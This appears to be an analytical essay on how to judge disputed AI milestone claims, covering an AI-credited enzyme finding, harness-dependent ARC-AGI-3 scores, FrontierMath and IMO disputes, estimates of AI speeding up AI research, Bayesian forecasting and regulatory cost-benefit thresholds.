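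The technical report offers some evidence for Anthropic's side. Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while it read the DNA. They trace this to signals inside Mythos 5, the model the agents ran on, that respond to repeated DNA. So the model probably saw the pattern in the DNA it was reading. That doesn't explain why the agent was reading that stretch or why it thought the repeats were worth reporting. A model that had learned from Mestre's drafts would also respond to repeated DNA.

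Two cheap experiments could help show whether Mythos 5 relied on Mestre's drafts. Anthropic could let an outsider ask the model, without internet or database access, what lies beside this enzyme in jumbo phages. If it described unpublished details from the drafts, Anthropic would have to explain how it knew them, although a failure to answer would prove little. The outsider could also give the same DNA to an older model, trained before Mestre's team began sharing its work. If that model flagged the repeats too, Mythos 5 wouldn't have needed the drafts to notice them.

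### Two meanings of "discovery"

People use "discovery" both for noticing something first and for explaining it. By Harrington's standard, nobody has discovered ART yet, unless Mestre's unpublished analyses show what it does. If noticing it first is enough, ART is a discovery, and Mestre may be the one who made it. The two complaints against Anthropic are therefore in tension, because the easier such a pattern is to notice, the less Claude could have taken from anyone.

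Anthropic used the looser meaning of "discovery" but oversold the result by comparing ART to CRISPR, which owes its reputation to the stricter meaning. Yoon and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, concluding that language models can "initiate biological discoveries", which Harrington could probably accept.

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own, even though ART may turn out to be useless. This is a claim about AI rather than biology, so it can be true whatever ART does. MIT Technology Review considers narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot, but says that arguing over whether Claude itself made a discovery reduces the result to either a breakthrough or a failure.

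The claim about AI still needs a baseline comparison, which wouldn't require a laboratory. Somebody could run an existing program for finding repeats in genomes on the DNA around the same 200,000 clusters of enzymes and see where ART ranks in the results. If it is among the first fifty, a biologist with ordinary software could have found it in an afternoon. If it is mixed in with 20,000 other repeats, most of them uninteresting, then the agent made a substantial contribution by recognising that this one was odd.

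## One model, two scores: GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A disputed benchmark score should be easier to settle than the function of a new enzyme system, because whoever holds the test can run it again. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 70.3 percent with another. Both scores are genuine, but people disagree about which one shows what the model can do.

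ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games played on a grid. The player gets no instructions, so it has to try things to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The nonprofit ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026 to track how far AI still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system as capable and adaptable as a person.

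A player scores lower on a level if it needs more actions than the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The baseline leaves out people who failed to finish a level, which may help explain why OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 percent.

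Frontier models scored under 1 percent when the benchmark came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize itself tests the models on its verified leaderboard, using games it hasn't published. It calls these games "semi-private" because a commercial model runs on its developer's servers, which receive each game as the model plays it. Developers must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it with a rule that it would retain users' data. ARC Prize uses a separate private set, which only a few trusted people can see, to decide its annual competition.

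Each verified score comes from a single run. Models can't search the web, and ARC Prize says it will declare any other tools it allows, such as the ability to run code.

The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. ARC Prize published twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in either the policy or the results post. This doesn't invalidate the scores, but a developer whose model had to stop at $10,000 could reasonably complain.

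### What the adapted setup changed

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and keep them throughout a game, but it has to decide what to write down.

The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer built for it. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning (the working text the model writes before answering) from one move to the next. It also summarises the record of play when the record gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize does not mention giving the model hints about the games or extra tools.

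OpenAI had asked for these changes in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff members, reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

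ARC Prize replied that a single setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was reporting both harnesses. These are the results for the leading models since then:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
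| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 81.2 percent comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The two scores may come from runs at different reasoning settings, and either would put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. Astra's 97.7 percent is from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the harness, but the run almost certainly used the adapter because the score is so far above Astra's standard one.

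So the choice of harness determines which model ranks first and whether the test can still separate the models. The standard scores are about 30 points apart, while the adapter scores are within three points of one another.

The results table can also mislead people about the speed of progress, because it gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model. It lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, a jump of 92 points in eight weeks. But the July figure is from the standard harness, while the September figure matches the adapter score. On the standard harness, the jump is 55 points.

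### Did the harness help too much, or hinder too much?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the sceptical case. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no reasoning effort, but 62.7 percent on the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, deciding for itself what to remember.

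A harness can supply part of a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one. On another game, it scored 0 percent with or without one. A harness that helps so unevenly may contain strategies that suit only some games.

Tools raise the same problem. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

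The adapter is easier to defend than PRO-LONG. A person who plays these games doesn't forget her plan after every move, so a harness that deletes the model's plan makes the comparison with people less fair. A common interface can also handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features that Claude's interface already had.

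The headline "from a harness, not the model" also misdescribes the progress. With the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.43 percent to 7.8, 62.7 and then 70.3 percent within the year. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent with much the same two memory features that the adapter provides. That was OpenAI's own run on the public games, which are harder than the hidden ones, so the comparison is rough. Still, although Astra needed these features to score near 100, they evidently don't produce such a score on their own.

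It's less clear which feature matters most. The score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent in the run with "no reasoning effort". If that setting switches the private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and compaction or some other difference between the interfaces would have to explain most of the gain. ARC Prize could find out by switching on one feature at a time.

The competition results show how well a cheaper model can do when people improve the harness, the software around it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card. Frieder also retrained and compressed the model, so the harness alone doesn't explain the score. Faisal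 reports that the best system on the final ranking scored 72.56 percent. The competition uses different hidden games, so these figures don't show that a small open model has overtaken GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Raising a score without changing the model

A made-up test shows how much the setup can matter. In each of its 100 games, exactly one of ten buttons opens a door, and an attempt ends after five presses. The model has no information about which button is right, so it presses them at random. If it has no record of which buttons it has tried, it opens the door with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

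| Setup | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One attempt per game, no memory | 41 |
| The best of ten such runs | 49 |
| One attempt, remembering the buttons already tried | 50 |
| Two attempts, no memory | 65 |
| Two attempts, remembering throughout | 100 |

The last row reaches 100 because two attempts allow ten presses, enough to try every button once, provided the right button stays the same between attempts. In all five rows, the model starts with no information about which button is right.

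Choosing the best of ten runs adds eight points through luck alone. A developer who repeated the test would probably lose those points but would keep the gain from memory. Whether to count that gain depends on what the score is for. A score meant to show what customers will get should include memory if the product has it. Anyone comparing the model with people should check whether the people could remember too, and how many attempts they had.

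ARC Prize's rule of one run per setting prevents most of this cherry-picking. Astra's headline score of 99.9 percent is still slightly cherry-picked, because it is the highest of six adapter runs at different effort levels. The other five scored between 96.7 and 98.6 percent, so the choice made little difference.

### The 25 percent on FrontierMath

An earlier OpenAI score, on FrontierMath, caused more trouble because outsiders couldn't see how the company had got it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25 percent, when no other model had passed 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it independently.

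Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different selection of the problems. OpenAI had mentioned "aggressive" computing settings in December, and its chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on an older benchmark, also confirmed that the public o3 was a different model. So nobody had shown that the 25 percent score was false, but it was a poor guide to how the public model would perform.

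OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI first disclosed this publicly in a revision of its paper on the day of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of it only in the following weeks. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was withholding some problems from OpenAI for independent tests. It admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier.

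Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. But a verbal promise from the company that announces the score is weak protection, and the people who wrote the problems had a right to know who was paying. ARC Prize also takes money from AI companies, but it publishes its donors' names and gives donors no special access to the hidden games. This avoids the two worst features of the FrontierMath arrangement.

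The gap between 10 and 25 percent is now of little use for judging what AI can do in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch AI used the same harness for every model and measured Claude Fable 5 at 87 percent on the benchmark's first three tiers and 88 percent on the fourth, which is the hardest. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on the fourth tier in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on that tier. Anyone who took the April 2025 retest as a sign that such problems would stay out of reach for a long time was proved wrong within about a year.

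### The "AGI era"

The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent. Gary Marcus disputed similar claims by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance, but wrote that success on ARC-AGI is "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI". He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

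ARC Prize largely agrees with him. It called the result a major milestone and reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It also said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Unlike much of life, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings.

So Marcus and ARC Prize can accept the score and still reject what OpenAI concluded from it. They need a definition of AGI from OpenAI. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Others use the term more loosely. Mowshowitz mentions that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

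A system could do accounts, contracts and software better than most professionals but need 5,000 practice rounds to learn a card game that a child picks up in ten. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, if those jobs and others like them make up most paid work, but not by ARC Prize's. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

This is why the dispute over the 70.3 and 100 percent scores is much easier to resolve than the one over AGI. Stating which harness produced each score resolves most of it, and another run can test what remains, but more runs of the model can't settle which definition of AGI to use.

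They could still make the word more testable. To test OpenAI's definition, they would have to list occupations, decide how to weight them, and have judges compare the system's work with that of professionals without knowing which is which. OpenAI already has a benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) found that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for the model. Since OpenAI has announced an AGI era, it could at least publish the result most relevant to its own definition.

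ARC Prize's definition is harder to confirm. One skill that people learn much faster than the system would count against a claim of AGI, but no finite set of games can show that the system could learn *any* human skill. ARC Prize therefore keeps building new tests as models master the old ones. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

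## How disputed milestones change forecasts

Forecasters often can't wait for a dispute about a milestone to end. Someone who has to publish a probability in June must decide how much weight to give a company's claim from May, even if nobody outside the company has checked it.

Bayes' rule offers a way to do this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. When new evidence arrives, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

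new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose a company announces that its model ran a month-long software project with no human help. Before the announcement, a forecaster put the chance that the model could do this at 20 percent. She thinks the company would be 90 percent likely to make the announcement if the model can do it, and 30 percent likely if it can't, because the company might overlook help from its engineers or a serious bug in the software. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 percent.

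Two forecasters may disagree mostly about the 30 percent chance of a false announcement. If a colleague thinks this company would make a false announcement only 3 percent of the time, his likelihood ratio is 30 and he ends up at 88 percent.

Next, an outside laboratory tests the model. The forecaster thinks the laboratory would confirm a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. Confirmation would therefore multiply her odds by 16, raising them to 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent. If the laboratory fails to confirm the claim, her probability drops to about 14 percent.

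Confirmation is much weaker evidence when the company picks the reviewers. If they would approve a true claim 90 percent of the time and a false one 45 percent of the time, a forecaster who gives the claim a 43 percent chance of being true should go up to only 60 percent after they approve it. If the only new evidence is that ten newspapers rewrote the press release, she should stay at 43 percent, because they would have done so whether or not the claim was true.

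A forecaster may ultimately want to know whether AI will run year-long projects by 2028. If she gives this a 50 percent chance when the claimed milestone is real and a 20 percent chance when it is not, her forecast is 26 percent before the announcement, 33 percent after it, and 48 percent once the laboratory confirms the claim.

People who believe such claims at once, or who ignore them until the dispute is over, lose accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If the forecaster's estimates are right, these are the expected scores for the claim about the month-long project:

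| Forecast | After the announcement | After outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent from the start | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 20 percent until the claim is certain | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Bayes' rule: 43 percent, then 92 percent | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Believing a reported milestone immediately harms a forecast most early on. Waiting does little harm at first, but it does a great deal if the forecaster is still waiting after good evidence has arrived.

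### Two gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same score on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, but different people had marked their models' answers. The IMO has six problems worth seven points each, and that year a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35. OpenAI had arranged the grading itself, using three former medallists who had to agree on each mark. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35, and the IMO's coordinators had marked its answers by the criteria they used for students.

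Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that outsiders didn't have the official marking guidelines, and that losing a single point would turn OpenAI's gold into silver. He worked for a rival, but he was right about the margin. OpenAI did publish its proofs, which counts in its favour. A company is less likely to publish a bad proof than to make a bad claim with no proof attached, since any mathematician can point out the gap.

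Official markers graded only the answers. The IMO said it could not validate how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

Google DeepMind's result made the argument over OpenAI's graders almost irrelevant to forecasts of whether any AI system would reach gold in 2025, but the argument still mattered a great deal to forecasts of which company would get there first. This is why forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for when a question or bet counts as answered.

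In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, recorded a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. An AI did reach gold, which was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by at least 2 to 1 on this subject. If no AI had reached gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only about 92 to 84, or 1.1 to 1.

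Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 percent. Under their rules, the hardest problem was usually number six. Neither company's model solved it, as he had expected.

Neither company had succeeded under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, whose organisers included Kevin Buzzard and Leonardo de Moura. The challenge required an open-source system that wrote its proofs in Lean, but both companies used private models that wrote in ordinary language. Yudkowsky had complained about the open-source rule when he made his prediction, because it could lead to a "no" even if an AI had the ability.

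Ambiguous deadlines can also cause disputes. On the prediction site Manifold, the deadline for gold in a market about the bet was originally "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began. In July 2024, when Google DeepMind had just scored one point short of gold, the market's creator changed the wording to "by the end of 2025". Without that change, traders could have argued that a gold in July 2025 came too late.

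### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their models to help design, train and debug the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Current forecasts depend most on whether this makes research much faster, which is much harder to judge than performance on an exam. If it does, each model could help produce a better one sooner.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed unaided an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

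Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't necessarily double the speed of the person using it. Suppose every task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person does the task by hand. At a 23 percent success rate, a task takes an average of 2.64 hours of human time, so the person works 1.13 times as fast as without AI. At 46 percent, it takes 1.95 hours, and the person works 1.54 times as fast. The effect also depends on which tasks people hand over. If staff gave the agents harder tasks in October than in March, the agents improved more than the success rates suggest. If staff had learned to avoid handing over tasks that agents fail, the agents improved less.

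OpenAI had published a different measure in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports it as 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures how much the staff use agents, including days that agents spend on dead ends.

Even useful work may not speed up research much if something else limits the research. Thomas Kwa of METR, the evaluation organisation, analysed what Anthropic's growing code output implies about the speed of its researchers. In the discussion of Kwa's analysis, one reader worked through a simple limit. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four hours deciding what to write, and can't do one without the other. If AI makes the coding instant, she can spend all eight hours deciding, so her useful output doubles and can't rise further. If her code output rises eightfold, either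 the two activities weren't so tightly linked or much of the extra code has little value.

Google DeepMind looked at overall progress instead. Its October 2026 safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

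Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he credited it for a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but did not say that the process runs on its own.

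The two statements can both be true. If improvements become 30 percent harder to find each year and AI makes researchers 30 percent faster, progress stays steady even though AI contributes to all of it. The number of releases is not much help in judging progress, because the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several versions of much the same advance. But the explanations for Argon are hard to reconcile. The October report credited computing and investment, while Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for a run of releases that began with Argon. He may have changed his mind or used "self-improvement" loosely, and the published remarks don't show which.

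### An outside estimate with most of the evidence removed

METR has made the most direct attempt to measure the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

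METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

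When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

These figures cover acceleration from every cause, including extra computing and staff. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

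Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

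METR's record is still a reason to take the estimate seriously. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team also hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. An evaluator that rejects weak arguments and expected a different answer is less likely to report a speed-up that isn't there, which lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

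The claims of autumn 2026 therefore concern quite different things:

| Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | How much staff use agents |
| OpenAI: 46 percent, up from 23 | Success on the tasks that staff hand to agents |
| Google DeepMind: no significant speed-up | Overall pace at Google DeepMind |
| Kavukcuoglu: a major factor | An executive's view of what caused recent gains |
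| METR: about twice as fast | Overall pace at Anthropic, from all causes |

Google DeepMind and METR give opposite answers to nearly the same question, but about different companies. Anthropic may simply have sped up more.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work also exposed a disagreement about a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

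Both descriptions fit 1.97, but they have different consequences if a company has promised to act at a certain level. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

To settle such a question cleanly, the rules would have to specify the starting period, the index, and whether internal models count. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The rules would also have to specify whether gains from extra computing count. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, AI's own effect is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is well short of two even though total progress has nearly doubled. If the threshold depends on a central estimate, the rules must also cover what happens when the uncertainty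 runs from 1.3 to 3.

### How forecasters used the estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated METR's report as the most important reason to change its forecast dates. The group is known for *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later.

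On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

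Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their existing forecasting model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those with a speed-up of that size in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because futures that match both figures tend to have slower growth.

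Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When a report is that unlikely under a model, either the report or the model may be wrong. Suppose METR would be six times as likely to publish such an estimate if the speed-up were that large as if it were smaller. Starting from 4 percent, the odds would rise from 1:24 to 1:4, a 20 percent chance that the speed-up is real. Someone who distrusted the model and started from 20 percent would reach 60 percent.

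Keeping only the matching futures treats the 1.7 speed-up as known, but it is uncertain. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same 80 percent share gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues didn't simply adopt February 2027 as their forecast. They looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but didn't reach strong conclusions.

Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent pace of progress, mid-2028 by extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the data comes from Anthropic. If its measurements are too optimistic, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

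The superhuman researcher milestone is also hard to resolve. Companies will rarely face the choice described in its definition, and a company that does may keep its decision secret. Forecasters may still be arguing about whether the milestone has been reached long after it has.

Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* reported in November that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

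The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives much later dates. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The word "every" makes the dates later, since slow progress in one occupation is enough to delay the milestone. The institute also collected the answers in April and May, before METR's report and the mathematical results of the autumn. Still, a gap of about 20 years is probably too large for wording and timing alone to explain. The panel seems to expect much slower progress than the AI Futures Project does, though some members may have changed their minds since.

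### Did it pay to discount early claims?

Forecasters have mostly lost little accuracy by distrusting individual announcements, such as OpenAI's false claim about Erdős problems in October 2025. Some have made larger errors by treating one disappointing release as a sign that AI progress in general was slowing.

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation of AI research within three years now looked roughly half as likely as before. If the length of the tasks models could handle kept doubling every 170 days, models would be four years away from completing month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later changed the forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than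 in 2025 to noticeably faster progress.

That makes the August 2025 adjustment look mistaken, but nobody can score it until August 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That range is far below 1.7 but close to the 1.3 implied by METR's figure for all developers, so the accuracy of his forecast depends on which of METR's numbers is right.

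In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the *AI 2027* scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, which supported readers who had discounted the scenario. In July, preliminary analysis of further data raised this to about 75 percent. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That is a single measure, while the earlier percentages combined many, so progress could still be behind the scenario on most of its other predictions.

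Repeated changes in one direction are a better sign of a forecasting mistake than a single major change, because a forecaster who can predict her next change should make it now. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major change after METR's report must have made a mistake earlier, since the companies had been saying much the same for months, but even a good forecaster will sometimes be surprised. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and much earlier in November. Three moves could be chance, but they suggest that the group was reacting too little each time.

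Forecasters also have reason to discount reassuring claims. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, partly because the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that such an acceleration was under way. The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up, which is also a company's account of its internal data.

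## How governments act on claims that are still disputed

An official may have to decide whether to warn banks, restrict a model or do nothing before anyone outside the company has checked its claim. Some of these choices are hard to undo, whereas a forecaster who gets a probability wrong can publish a better one next month. Acting on a false claim wastes money and can hold back useful products, while ignoring a true one can leave people open to a preventable attack.

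### When a doubtful claim is worth acting on

A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Officials should act if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *L* is the loss they would avoid by acting if it is true, and *C* is the cost of acting. The lowest probability at which acting makes sense is therefore *C*/*L*.

Suppose a company tells a financial regulator that its unreleased model can break into the payment software most banks use. If this is true and the company sells the model, criminals will cause $2 billion in losses. The regulator considers three responses:

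| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the claim is true | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask banks to install overdue security updates | $5 million | $400 million | 1.25% |
| Delay the model for a month while an outside laboratory tests it | $20 million | $500 million | 4% |
| Keep the model off the market for good | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | 75% |

The $500 million in the second row is a net figure. If the laboratory confirms the claim, the regulator will keep the model off the market, which avoids $2 billion in losses but costs $1.5 billion. If the laboratory refutes it, the company can start selling.

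If the claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, either of the first two responses is worthwhile on its own, while a permanent ban would lose $1.3 billion on average. The delay makes sense even then because the regulator can reverse it, so if the claim is false, the mistake costs $20 million instead of $1.5 billion.

The responses also affect one another. Once the banks have installed the updates, only $1.6 billion in losses remains. The ban is then justified only if the claim is at least 94 percent likely to be true, and the delay only if it is at least 20 percent likely. A regulator who thinks the claim is 10 percent likely to be true should therefore stop after the updates.

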